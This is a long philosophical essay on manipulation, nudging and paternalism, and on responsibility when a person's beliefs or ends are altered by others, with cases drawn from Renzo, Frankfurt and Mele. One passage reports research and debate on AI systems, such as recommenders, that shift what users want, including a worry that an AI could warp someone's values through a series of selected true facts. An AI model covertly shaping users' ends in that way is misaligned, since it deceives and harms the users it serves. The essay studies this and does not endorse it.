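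There are also ordinary reasons to be cautious about self-reports. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's reports of their own values vary with the order of the questions and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that merely asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may incline them to say it did. Testimony is least useful where the interference has been most thorough. Colm's neuroscientists, for example, could presumably have made Dara say sincerely that she had always hated the man in the warehouse.

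Ruth's reaction to learning the truth is better evidence, but it matters which truth she learns. Suppose she reads that Summit pays its growers badly. If she goes back to Harbour, she probably still cares about the growers and was wrong about the facts, just as Todd's drivers would probably turn round if they heard that the road to Pinsk was open. If she keeps buying Summit, she may have a new end, distrust the report, or have got used to the taste.

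Suppose instead she learns how the advertisement worked. The agency had paired the packet with pictures of young climbers until viewers wanted to be like them. This doesn't contradict anything she believes about tea or wages. If she is disgusted and stops buying Summit, that doesn't show that the advertisement left her ends unchanged. She may really have wanted the glamour until she learned where the wish came from.

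One could also ask whether she approves of the change. For systems that recommend things to read or watch, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on the platform, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking afterwards favours the thorough manipulator, since a man whose captors have brainwashed him into loving them will be glad they did. Asking in advance avoids this but would also rule out some good changes. A boy who despises opera, for example, might refuse to let anyone teach him to enjoy it. In any case, approval shows only whether Ruth welcomed a change, not whether it was to her ends or her beliefs, since she could resent either.

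It may be more informative to watch her when the explanations predict different choices. An observer could offer her a third tea, in a dull packet, with a reliable certificate of what the growers earn. She should take it if she cares about the growers, but stay with Summit if she wants to be like the climbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case at a poker table. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and thinks, given the odds, that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to lose because it will flatter Bob, and his confidence makes her think he has the tens. The two reward functions are opposites, but the call fits both. In practice, one could find out what Alice wants by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

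But new situations help only if the person's ends and her way of pursuing them stay much the same from one to the next. An observer who saw a perfectly rational person in enough different situations could work out her reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. If the person might be irrational in any way at all, he could work out nothing about it, because the proof holds even if he knows what she would do in every situation. And assuming that Ruth's ends have stayed the same is awkward when the question is whether somebody changed them.

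*Human irrationality* (2021), a paper on how robots might infer what people want, argues that irrational behaviour gives extra information to an observer who has a correct model of the irrationality. Suppose Ruth is so averse to walking that she nearly always takes whatever tea is on the nearest shelf, even when she regrets it later. If she crosses the shop for Summit, she must want it badly, whereas someone without her failing might cross the shop for a slight preference. The paper also warns that an observer who wrongly assumes people are rational can end up worse off than if he had ignored their behaviour. But an observer can't get a model of Ruth's laziness from her behaviour alone, because she would act the same way if she simply disliked walking more than she liked any tea.

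Looking inside the agent might settle some cases. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that he would have to be sure that a variable with a name like "Bob's behaviour" really represents Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, an investigator would first have to discover what in it represents the cards and what represents Bob's behaviour.

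Ordinary deception can usually still be identified as a change of means. The drivers at the fork say they were going to Pinsk, turn back when they learn the truth, and would have taken any other road that led there. We would have to attribute a bizarre planner to them to maintain that their ends had changed. A skilful change of ends is much harder to detect, because the new end would shape what the person says, how she reacts to the truth and what she does next. This is a problem for any theory that excuses people whose ends someone else has implanted, since the most complete cases will leave the least evidence.

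### Nudges and people's own ends

Governments run into the same problem when they say they are helping people to get what they already want. Paternalism is interference with a person for her own good. An ends paternalist steers people towards goals they don't share, as a government might by promoting sexual abstinence to people who see no point in it. A means paternalist accepts people's goals but corrects how they pursue them, as someone would by stopping the drinker from mixing petrol with his tonic. Most people find means paternalism much easier to accept.

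Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, defend a mild form of paternalism that relies mainly on nudges. A nudge influences people's choices while leaving them free to choose differently. Some nudges inform people, such as a warning on a cigarette packet. Others change how the choice is set up, as when an employer enrols all new staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". He compares them to a satellite navigation device, which helps drivers get where they already want to go.

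Thaler and Sunstein think people need nudges because they are prone to inertia, inattentive, too optimistic and too easily swayed by the present. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a claim about planners. A man who says he wants to lose weight but eats cake every afternoon may want to be thin and be bad at resisting cake, or he may prefer cake to being thin and be good at getting it. The nudger accepts the first explanation and moves the cake out of sight. The man's stated wish to lose weight is some evidence for that explanation, but people often say what they think others expect to hear.

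Scoccia makes this complaint in *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018). Libertarian critics had argued that smoking and overeating are often rational and that nudges against them impose ends that people reject. Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether such behaviour is rational, but he agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously enough. If many smokers put pleasure ahead of a longer life, a nudge against smoking doesn't help them achieve their own ends. Scoccia concludes that the nudges can be defended only by appeal to what is prudent for people, and that this will often amount to ends paternalism.

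Sunstein's partial answer is that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, and because a nudge leaves them free to reject it, those who really prefer to smoke can go on smoking. That is an important difference from a ban. However, nudges work largely because people don't get round to rejecting them. Inertia can keep a person in a pension plan she would have joined anyway, but it could just as well keep her in one that doesn't suit her, so her staying is weak evidence that the plan serves her ends.

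Scoccia's objection supposes that people have true preferences for the nudger to respect or ignore. A more radical objection uses the research that nudgers themselves rely on to question whether people have such preferences. Psychologists often get different answers when they ask people to choose between the same options presented in different but equivalent ways. Thaler and Sunstein have acknowledged that in many areas of life people lack clear and stable preferences, and that this makes it hard to say what the word "preference" means. They have also suggested that what is good for a person is what she would choose with complete information, unlimited powers of thought and perfect self-control. But if her wants take shape only when someone puts a choice to her in a particular way, there may be no definite set of wants from which this ideal version of her could start. She might become better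 informed and more self-controlled by many different routes, and want different things at the end of each. If so, in many cases she would have no real ends for the nudger to respect or ignore.

Sarah Conly, a philosopher who favours outright bans in some cases, replies that most of this instability concerns means. She thinks people know their ends but are unsure how to achieve them, and so are easily swayed in choosing the means. This is plausible for the largest ends, such as health, which hardly anyone stops caring about because a questionnaire is worded differently. But the man with the cake cares about both health and pleasure, and the nudger needs to know how much of one he would give up for the other. Most people make that choice only in particular cases, such as whether to eat a slice of cake, and could well have no answer to the general question.

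The economist Douglas Bernheim offers a more cautious defence. Even if people have no complete set of true preferences, they sometimes misunderstand their options, and we can call that a mistake without guessing at their deeper preferences. The drinker with the petrol has made this kind of mistake, because he would never knowingly choose petrol over gin, however the choice was presented. Johanna Thoma adds that, without clear evidence of such a misunderstanding, we should presume that people's choices serve their desires. This makes means paternalism defensible, but in far fewer cases. It covers Ruth if she was wrong about the growers' pay, but probably not the man with the cake, who understands what he is choosing.

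Still, this may be too strict about harm that builds up slowly. No single slice of cake noticeably affects anyone's health, so a man who cares about his health may be right each time he decides that one more won't hurt. After ten years he may have a heart condition he would never have chosen. Something seems to have gone wrong by his own standards, even though he made no mistake about any slice.

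### When influence shapes the preferences

Sunstein also argues that nudging is unavoidable. Every website has some design, and a cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere. If customers eat more of whatever comes first, she can't avoid influencing them, so she may as well put the salad first.

Over a longer period, though, the layout may affect what customers like as well as what they pick. People tend to grow fond of things they see often. They may also take a default as advice, or try something because it is in front of them and find they enjoy it. If influencing people's choices is permissible because it is unavoidable, influencing their ends should be permissible for the same reason. The argument from inevitability then supports both kinds of paternalism or neither, and supporting both would be awkward for people who promise to respect others' ends.

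Sunstein grants that a label showing a car's fuel economy draws attention to fuel at the expense of speed or looks, and may affect what buyers value. He thinks such effects are usually too modest to worry about. That may be right for cars, but it is harder to believe when a school has to decide whether children attend religious education unless their parents object, or only if their parents ask for it. The school can't avoid choosing a default, and its choice might affect what some of the children care about for the rest of their lives.

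"As judged by themselves" doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't specify when people are to judge. Suppose there is strong evidence that most people who take up some pursuit come to wish they hadn't. A government that steered people away from it would be changing their ends, but would make them better off by their own later judgement. The standard would therefore allow this, although it was meant to restrict paternalists to changing means.

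Sunstein has more recently suggested paying attention to what people want to decide for themselves. Someone who finds pensions tedious may prefer that her employer choose for her, and in that case, he argues, a default respects her wishes and isn't paternalistic. This is a good defence of some defaults, but to choose a plan the employer still needs some idea of her ends, or of what is useful to nearly everyone.

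Some writers on paternalism therefore turn from each person's own ends to what John Rawls called primary goods, such as health, income and liberty, which are useful to people whatever they want. A government can promote these without claiming to know anyone's deepest preferences. But pleasure isn't usually on the list, and people disagree about how much income a little more health is worth. Such a policy doesn't help someone who wants to trade health for pleasure to do so. It may still be a good policy, but the case for it no longer rests on how she ranks her own ends.

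### Ends still in the making

People who study how AI systems influence their users face similar problems. Carroll and colleagues discuss diagrams that show a user's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system as separate items, with arrows for what affects what. They concede that the boundaries between these items are hard to draw, and that an AI system might not represent the world in such terms at all. It could end up influencing what a user wants even if no step in its planning looks like an attempt to do so. They also discuss proposals to compare a user's preferences with what they would have become without the system. But it isn't clear what "without the system" means. She might have used a competitor's product, seen posts in random order or read a book, and each could have left her wanting something different.

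In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, several argued that people's long-term goals are too unsettled for a sharp line between manipulation and good advice. An agent with one fixed goal could count as manipulation anything that made it give up that goal. People are still finding out what they want, and when they object to manipulation, they object partly to how someone has interfered with that process. One participant replied that many cases remain easy. For example, if someone tells a woman that a shop is closed, she changes her plans but keeps her final ends. But he also worried that an AI system might warp his values by telling him a series of facts, which a test that looks only for false beliefs would not detect.

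Requiring a good adviser to provide information without minding what the other person ends up wanting would condemn a lot of good teaching. A teacher who doesn't care whether her pupils understand something will probably explain it badly, and understanding often changes what people want. Suppose a surgeon takes his daughter to the hospital every Saturday while she is deciding what to do with her life. She has no settled ambition for him to replace and no plan for him to correct, and by the end of the year she wants to be a surgeon. Asking whether he let her see the parts of the job he hates would be more useful than asking whether he changed her ends or her means.

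## Misleading an agent whose ends stay its own

The man at the fork doesn't change the drivers' ends, but they still arrive in Minsk. Who is responsible for that matters little, but the question becomes pressing when the deceived person kills someone. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) examines it through a set of cases about a bomb.

### Three ways to be wrong about a bomb

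In the case he calls Bomb, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb and kill many innocent people. Al knows this is false. Bianca can kill Clint without significant sacrifice, so she reasonably believes that she has a duty to do it. In Bomb II, an optical illusion caused by odd lighting in the building gives her equally strong evidence, and nobody lies to her. In Bomb III, Al is careful and persuades her in good faith, but he is wrong.

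In all three cases, Clint is innocent, and Bianca takes the same care and has the same final end, presumably to save the people she thinks are in danger. Al's lie changes only her belief about what will save them, so he influences her through her means, one of the routes described earlier.

Renzo asks whether Bianca is liable to defensive harm, meaning whether Clint could kill her to save himself without wronging her. He also asks whether the answer depends on what misled her. It is hard to see why it should, since the lie and the honest mistake look the same to her. Yet many people feel that Al's lie should count somewhat in her favour.

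For the sake of argument, Renzo follows Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka in basing liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. A person can be responsible in this sense without being blameworthy. It may be enough that Bianca chose to attack Clint and could foresee some chance, however small, that she was wrong about him. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016) similarly argues that people who cause a wrongful harm through a justified but mistaken belief can be liable for it even though they are not culpable.

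### Has Al taken over Bianca's agency?

If Al's lie removed Bianca's responsibility for the threat to Clint, she wouldn't be liable, and it would be easy to explain why the lie protects her. People are morally responsible only for what comes from their own exercise of agency. Al chose the evidence, foresaw what Bianca would conclude from it and got the result he intended, while she doesn't understand that she is attacking an innocent man. One might therefore say that he has taken over her agency and that the killing is really his act. Criminal lawyers have a similar idea when they call someone an innocent agent.

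Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, gives a Kantian version of this argument. She starts from Kant's remark that the victim of a lying promise cannot contain the end of the action in himself. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it next week, but intends to keep it. The lender thinks she is helping him have the money for a week, but she is helping him have it for good. Even if she wouldn't have minded, she never gets the chance to choose that end, because she doesn't know her act will serve it. If she saw through the promise and gave him the money anyway, she would be making a gift instead of a loan. Korsgaard concludes that the liar uses the lender's reason as a tool. He works out what to say to get the decision he wants, and her decision becomes a link in a chain of events that he began.

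Bianca is in a similar position. She thinks she is saving a crowd, but Al is using her to kill a man he dislikes. Renzo quotes Korsgaard's claim that someone in this position "doesn't know what the real end of the action is" and so can't make that end her own.

This is a good description of what Al does to Bianca, and it distinguishes the cases, which her ignorance alone does not. An optical illusion has no purpose for her to share. When Al is honestly mistaken, he and Bianca both want to save the crowd. The lie is the only case in which Al has an end that she can't choose because he has hidden it from her.

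But it doesn't follow that the killing isn't her act. Bianca knows that she is killing Clint, intends to kill him, and does so for an end of her own. She just can't choose Al's end as well. Korsgaard uses the argument to explain what the liar is responsible for. If he had put the facts honestly before another person, his responsibility would have ended where hers began. By lying he takes charge of the outcome, so the results are his, at least in his own conscience. But they may be just as much hers. In Kant's example, someone lies to a murderer, saying that his intended victim is not at home. The victim has slipped out, and the murderer meets him and kills him. Kant thought the liar might justly be accused of causing the death, but he surely didn't think this made the murderer innocent. Admittedly, the lie misled the murderer only about where to look.

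### Buss on deliberating from false beliefs

Sarah Buss denies that deception undermines autonomy. As Martin and Strudler (2012) present her argument in *Much Ado About Truth*, a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent her from making such a choice, so it doesn't undermine her autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

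The argument is persuasive when applied to Bianca. She considers the evidence, draws the conclusion it supports and acts on it. She would have done the same if the lighting had fooled her, and nobody would say that the lighting had taken over her agency. Her deliberation is no worse when the misleading evidence comes from Al.

Someone might answer, in Barbara Herman's phrase, that when Al lies, Bianca's reasons are not her own "all the way down". Renzo replies that in a sense nobody's reasons are, because everyone has to respond to circumstances as they appear. Bianca would have spared Clint if she had known more, but that is equally true when the lighting misleads her or when Al is honestly mistaken, so it does not distinguish the lie from those cases.

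Martin and Strudler think Buss makes autonomy too easy to achieve. They imagine scientists who take a man from his armchair, put his brain in a vat and give it the experiences of a normal life. Every morning he seems to choose pancakes for breakfast, and he sees the choice as justified. But there are no pancakes, and he no longer has a mouth. They think he plainly doesn't choose autonomously. They conclude that the deeper someone's factual error, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

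Bianca's error is deep, since she mistakes an innocent man for a mass murderer, and it isn't her fault. So they could reasonably say that her choice is less than fully autonomous. But that wouldn't show that Al's lie makes a special difference. Martin and Strudler add that the pancake eater's autonomy would also suffer if he had fallen into the vat by accident. By the same reasoning, the illusion damages Bianca's autonomy as much as the lie does.

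Martin and Strudler also have an argument that does require a deceiver. It draws on Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes slowly wins Cordelia's trust, makes her fall in love with him and abandons her. By trusting him completely, they argue, she let him decide what she would believe, so he took away her freedom when he betrayed her trust. But if Bianca relies on Al in this way, she relies on him just as much when he is honest. Al treats her differently when he betrays her trust, but it is less clear that she then has any less control over herself.

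The Kantians and Buss may disagree less than they seem to. In *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a patient's decision about treatment less autonomous. But he thinks she must meet a stricter standard of knowledge to consent to the treatment than to decide autonomously. Bianca's decision to attack Clint could likewise be her own, even though she never consented to serve Al's purpose.

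Some philosophers would still say that being subject to another person's will makes someone less free and less responsible in a way that natural causes do not. De Marco and Cyr group several such views and raise various challenges for them in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024). Renzo's solution doesn't depend on any of these views, because he doesn't claim that Al's lie makes Bianca less responsible.

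### The Pre-emption Principle

Renzo accepts Buss's point and grants that Bianca is equally responsible in all three cases. But he argues that her liability is different when Al lies, because Al then owes her something.

On his account, Al gives Bianca misleading reasons for belief, which give her apparent reasons for action that differ from her real ones. Hitting her on the head would also stop her from doing what she has reason to do, but it wouldn't be manipulation, because a manipulator uses his victim's own deliberation against her. Trying harder to do the right thing only makes her more likely to fail. The manipulator must also intend this. If Desdemona's maid had left the handkerchief in Cassio's room by accident, she would have misled Othello without manipulating him.

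Renzo's Pre-emption Principle applies when three conditions hold:

1. The agent acts on apparent reasons that do not match her actual reasons.
2. The manipulator has intentionally produced the mismatch by interfering with her deliberation.
3. The manipulator acts culpably or recklessly.

The manipulator's liability then pre-empts the agent's, so he, instead of her, is liable to bear at least some of the burdens that result from her act, provided that making him bear them will achieve the aim that justifies imposing them.

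The argument for the principle begins with the claim that Al wrongs Bianca, separately from wronging Clint. He prevents her from responding to her real reasons, and he makes matters worse by leading her to violate her serious duty not to harm innocent people. Patricia Greenspan similarly finds the problem with manipulation in the unfair terms of social exchange it sets up. Someone who violates a duty normally acquires a further duty to make up for it. Renzo argues that because Al's lie has exposed Bianca to Clint's defensive attack, Al must protect her from it, even if he has to die to save her life.

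So if Clint can save himself by killing either of them, he ought to kill Al. Killing Bianca instead would wrong her, so she isn't liable. When the lighting misleads her, nobody owes her this protection. When Al is honestly mistaken, he hasn't wronged her, so he doesn't owe it either. In both cases, she remains as liable as her responsibility makes her.

Al's debt to Bianca does not obviously restrict what Clint may do, however. The shopkeeper whose shop blew up could bill the landlord and leave him to recover the money from the man with the grudge. Renzo answers that liability depends partly on fairness between the people who might bear a loss. Imposing the loss on one person can be unfair because she is less responsible, but also because someone else owes it to her to bear it. The debts also differ in practice, because the landlord could get his money back later but Bianca could never get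 her life back, so Al must meet his debt now or not at all. The principle is therefore more convincing for death and serious injury than for bills, where Clint might lose a good deal of time and money by having to pursue Al.

### Dividing the costs

To find Al's share of the costs of what Bianca does, Renzo asks what she would be liable for if her apparent reasons had been real. She bears those costs, and Al bears the rest. If Clint had really been about to set off the bomb, attacking him would not have made Bianca liable for anything, so Al bears the whole cost of defending Clint.

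Suppose, however, that Bianca can kill Clint either with a gun or with a grenade that will also severely injure Dan, an innocent bystander, and she throws the grenade. Even if the bomb had been real, she would have had no good reason to harm Dan. Al is still liable for the costs of defending Clint, but Bianca is liable for the costs of defending Dan. Dan may push the grenade away even if this hurts her.

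A manipulated agent can be liable to more harm than her manipulator. In another of Renzo's cases, Al knows that Clint's coffee cup is empty but tells Bianca to push Clint before he spills coffee on her new dress. Bianca instead throws a heavy object at Clint, which will severely injure him. Even a real threat to her dress wouldn't have justified that, so she bears most of the liability. Whether Al is liable for any of the excess harm depends partly on whether he could have foreseen that she would overreact.

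Othello fails this test. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, he would have had no right to kill her, so she may defend herself against him despite Iago's lies. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat every manipulated person as a mere instrument.

### When the deceiver is out of reach

Al's obligation to bear the harm protects Bianca only if harming him can save Clint. Suppose Al forged the evidence in another country and posted it to her. Clint can't then defend himself by harming Al, so Renzo concludes that Bianca is liable in the same way as when the lighting or an honest mistake misleads her.

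On Renzo's view, Bianca's responsibility is enough to make her liable, but Al's debt prevents her from being liable while Clint can harm Al instead. Her liability therefore depends on where Al happens to be, which may seem strange. One could instead say, adapting an idea of Victor Tadros's, that both are liable all along but that Clint would wrong Bianca by harming her when he could harm Al. Renzo sees little point in calling someone liable to a harm that would wrong her. But this description has an advantage here, because it explains why Clint may harm Bianca as soon as Al is out of reach.

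If Bianca survives Clint's defence with a broken arm, Al should still compensate her when somebody finds him. Renzo means the principle to cover manipulators' duties to make amends in general. Someone who manipulates a woman into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes her the extra cost, and someone who manipulates her into becoming estranged from her family has a duty to help them reconcile.

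The proviso matters even when Al isn't abroad. Bianca is the one attacking Clint, and killing Al wouldn't normally stop her. The principle affects what happens during the attack only if Clint can save himself by harming either Al or Bianca, or if Bianca can redirect his defence towards Al or use Al as a shield. In most real attacks, Clint would have to stop the attacker herself, and the principle would help Bianca only afterwards, when someone has to pay for the injuries.

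Clint might also have no idea that Al is involved. Renzo thinks that if Clint then shoots at Bianca when he could have saved himself by killing Al, he wrongs her but may have an excuse. Renzo also thinks that Bianca may divert the harm to Al, but leaves open whether she may kill Clint in self-defence. Killing her was unnecessary given the facts but necessary given Clint's evidence.

### Is Al's greater responsibility enough?

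An obvious objection is that the principle is unnecessary. McMahan measures responsibility by how likely an act is to cause unjust harm, given the agent's evidence, and how serious the harm would be. Al knows that Clint is innocent, while Bianca has overwhelming evidence that he isn't, so Al is much more responsible for the threat. This difference in responsibility alone seems to make Al the one Clint should harm.

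Renzo agrees that Al is liable on this ground, just as he would be if he had hired a killer, but argues that Al is also liable because of what he did to Bianca. To separate the two grounds, Renzo describes a case in which Al has good but misleading evidence that Clint has a bomb. Al worries that Bianca won't act, so he makes her falsely believe that the explosion would kill someone she cares about, and she attacks Clint. Al and Bianca are equally responsible by McMahan's measure, since their evidence makes the risk to an innocent man equally low and the harm is the same. Renzo suggests that Al is nevertheless the one who is liable, because he manipulated her, but concedes that some readers may not share this intuition.

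There is a good reason not to share it. The attack on Clint is unjust because he has no bomb, and Al didn't lie about that. Al's lie explains why Bianca was willing to act, not why the act was unjust. He certainly owes her something for frightening her and drawing her into a killing, but it is doubtful that he owes her his life.

Renzo adds that even if the principle and the appeal to greater responsibility always led to the same verdicts, the principle would draw attention to a morally important fact that the other approach leaves out. The insurance case partly supports him. The manipulator in that case threatens no third person, so only the wrong he did to the buyer can explain what he owes her. This shows that manipulators owe something to their victims, but not that what they owe limits what other people may do in self-defence.

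Another problem is that the principle requires an intention to mislead. Suppose Al jokes to Bianca that Clint is about to set off a bomb, knowing she will take it as a joke but reckless about who else can hear. Esther overhears, believes him and attacks Clint. The principle doesn't protect her, because Al never meant to mislead her. Renzo is inclined to accept a broader principle without this requirement, though he doesn't defend it. The broader principle handles Esther's case better, since Al's recklessness put her in danger. But under it, a manipulator would owe his victim protection for the same reason a reckless joker does, namely that he wrongly caused her mistake.

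### Mistakes about right and wrong

Renzo's account of manipulation also covers moral mistakes, such as the woman's belief that her values allow punitive torture. Suppose she then tortures a prisoner, and the man who convinced her knew she was mistaken. All the conditions of the principle seem to hold. If her apparent reasons had been real, torture would have been permissible and she would not have been liable for anything. So he, not she, should bear all the harm involved in defending the prisoner.

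The same reasoning could excuse Othello. Suppose Iago had convinced him both that Desdemona was unfaithful and that a husband may kill an unfaithful wife. If both beliefs had been true, Othello would have done nothing wrong, so on this reasoning his liability would pass to Iago. But it is hard to accept that a manipulator could relieve the person he manipulates of more liability by further corrupting that person's moral beliefs.

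Renzo develops the principle for cases like Bomb, and he could restrict it to mistakes of fact. Or he could say that the torturer had poor reasons for her belief. Al can forge evidence of a bomb that would convince a careful person, but it is hard to imagine an equally convincing argument for torturing prisoners. If she accepted a bad argument with a screaming prisoner in front of her, the mistake was partly her own, and she should bear the consequences of that part. This reply works best if most people can recognise serious wrongs by thinking about them. Rosen's slaveholder makes that assumption harder to accept, because he may have grown up among people who all thought slavery permissible.

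The principle could also make followers' protection depend, oddly, on whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose two preachers give the same sermon, calling for violence against a minority. One believes every word, and the other wants the minority's land. Their followers listen with equal care and commit the same crimes. The principle could protect only the cynic's followers, because the believer doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The minority would then have to direct its defence at the cynic where it could, and spare his followers, but wouldn't owe the believer's followers the same restraint. Bianca also gains protection when Al is lying rather than mistaken, but that is easier to accept because she acted reasonably and the preachers' followers probably did not.

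### Believing too easily

Blame is simpler in the original cases. Bianca has the same excuse of blameless ignorance as Dara had when Colm showed her the forged demolition papers. The excuse holds equally well after a lie, an illusion or an honest mistake, because it depends on her evidence and how carefully she weighed it. In a footnote, Renzo considers Carolina Sartorio's objection that a manipulated person may not be responsible at all if responsibility requires knowing what one is doing. He answers that Bianca is equally ignorant in all three cases, so her ignorance can't explain why the lie should make a difference.

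The excuse fails if she should have known better. Suppose Al shows her only an anonymous note, and she attacks Clint without looking in his bag, where she would have found just a sandwich. Martin and Strudler make a similar distinction with Columbus. If he sailed for India because he trusted the science of his day, he took a reasonable gamble. If he rejected the best available evidence and followed an astrologer, the mistake was his own fault, and he was still responsible for his choice.

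How carefully a person should check what she is told depends mostly on what her mistake would do to others and how much time she has. A driver who asks a stranger for directions risks a wasted afternoon, so she can take his word. Someone about to kill a man needs much better evidence than a stranger's word, unless many people might die if she waited a few minutes to get it. Othello had time to ask Cassio about the accusation, but he didn't do so until Desdemona was dead.

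Trusting people is not in itself careless. On the Kantian view that Korsgaard describes, people shouldn't act on the assumption that others will behave badly. That helps to excuse Bianca for believing Al. But she owes Clint the same generosity, and she fails to show it if she accepts on Al's word alone that Clint is a mass murderer.

Believing Al's lie is also weaker evidence that Bianca was careless than falling for an optical illusion would be. An illusion stays the same when she hesitates, but Al can answer each of her doubts with another forged document. He may have chosen her because she frightens easily, and designed his story for her. A fairly careful person might therefore see through an illusion and still believe Al.

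It is less clear how the Pre-emption Principle applies to a careless Bianca. If the test is whether her act would have been justified had her beliefs been true, her carelessness makes no difference, since she sincerely believed there was a bomb. But in discussing Othello, Renzo asks what would follow if the facts had been as Othello had reason to believe. An anonymous note might give Bianca reason to call the police, but not to kill anyone. This version of the test seems better, and under it she loses much of her protection.

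Yet Al set out to exploit Bianca's carelessness, and it would be odd if Clint could toss a coin to decide which of them to kill. Al's greater responsibility for the threat better explains why Clint should still kill Al if he can. If Clint survives with hospital bills, it seems fair to make Bianca pay a small part of them.

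## Giving an agent ends it did not choose

Bianca's excuse is that she is blamelessly wrong about the bomb. Dara has no such excuse once Colm's neuroscientists have altered her, because she knows what the fire will do and wants the man dead. If she has an excuse, it must lie in how she came to have that end. Some well-known theories of responsibility rule out this kind of excuse, because they make responsibility depend only on what an agent is like when she acts.

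### Frankfurt's theory and a thorough manipulator

The best known of these theories is Harry Frankfurt's, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. He calls a craving for a drug a first-order desire, and a wish to have or act on that craving a second-order desire. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, recounts Frankfurt's example of a willing drug addict. His addiction is so severe that he will take the drug whatever he thinks about it, but he is content with his craving and wants it to move him, so he may still be to blame for taking the drug. An unwilling addict hates her craving and takes the drug even though she doesn't want to act on it, so she may have an excuse.

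Frankfurt's theory explains why a kleptomaniac seems less responsible than an ordinary thief. It has trouble with a case in which neuroscientists implant in someone both a desire to rob a shop and the wish to have that desire. In Todd's version, they add the wish because they want their victim to be responsible for the robbery. If they had implanted only the desire to rob, he might have resembled the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt could have excused him. Because they also implanted the wish, the theory gives him no excuse. It seems strange that he should lose his excuse because he was manipulated more thoroughly.

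Frankfurt accepts this result. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as his responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way". He added that a person's desires must be fairly well integrated with the rest of his psychology. That rules out crude implants, since a lone murderous desire in a gentle person would fit with nothing else she wanted. But the neuroscientists can meet this requirement by changing more of her psychology.

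Frankfurt's critics also ask why a second-order desire should count as more the agent's own than a first-order one. Adding a third-order desire that endorses the second-order one wouldn't help, because the neuroscientists could supply that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* notes that similar cases also cause difficulties for the theories of Susan Wolf and John Martin Fischer, which rely on other features of the agent.

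### Chuck and Sally

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses two imagined killers to argue that an agent's past matters. As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it. He wanted to do as he pleased and reject conventional morality without qualms, so he set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty, and succeeded. He later stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

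Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on earth. Her values kept her from even wanting to do anyone serious bodily harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that would have competed with Chuck's and implanted his. They left her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had always found unpleasant. She reflects on the desire and finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason to spare George as long as she can get away with killing him, and she kills him that afternoon.

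Chuck and Sally both endorse the desires they act on, and those desires fit with their other values, so Frankfurt must hold both responsible. Yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. The review of *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could reply that Sally is not herself that day and doesn't really identify with her new desires. But identification would then depend on how it came about, which Frankfurt explicitly called irrelevant.

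In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, Mele (2025) calls his position externalism. An agent's internal condition is everything true of her psychology at a time, leaving out how she came to be that way. Externalists hold that people are sometimes responsible for an act partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that led to it. In such cases, they would not have been responsible if they had reached the same condition by a different route and done the same thing.

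Mele uses "value" to mean something a person both wants and believes to be good. The psychologists therefore change Sally's beliefs as well as her desires. Her case still differs from Bianca's, because Sally has no false belief about George that the facts could correct, and her learning that he was harmless wouldn't save him.

### The conditions of the bypassing view

Defenders of the bypassing view say that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling her mental life, including her capacities to assess her values critically, to endorse them or not, and to keep or change them as a result. Chuck used these capacities to make himself worse, but Sally never had a chance to use them on Chuck's values before those values became hers. By the time she did reflect, she had only his values to reflect with.

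Bypassing alone can't excuse an agent, because much everyday influence probably works this way. Mele's example is Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Every day he has a few urges to snack. He can resist them all but sometimes gives in. Suppose someone flashes subliminal messages at him that produce one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about one in twenty of these. It is hard to believe that Carl is responsible for the snacks he eats because of his own urges but not for those he eats because of the messages.

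Mele's earlier work emphasised whether a person can get rid of a value. He calls a value practically unsheddable if she can't get rid of it, given her psychology and the way the world is. In one of his imaginary cases, Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of values. She chose none of them, but she can drop any of them at will, and Mele argues that she may therefore hold them autonomously. However, this tests whether a value is the agent's own, but doesn't settle whether she is responsible for an act. De Marco (2022) points out in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that someone can be compelled to have an attitude without being compelled to act on it.

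In his 2019 book, which Mele quotes in the later paper, he gives a fuller condition for acts. An agent does not act freely and is not morally responsible if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until the manipulators got hold of her, her system of values prevented her from even acquiring a desire to do this sort of thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having that long-standing system of values.
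3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values so that the act attracted her.
4. As a result, either she is unable to do anything else intentionally at the time, or she is able to, but only because of values that also came from the manipulation and are radically unlike those it erased.

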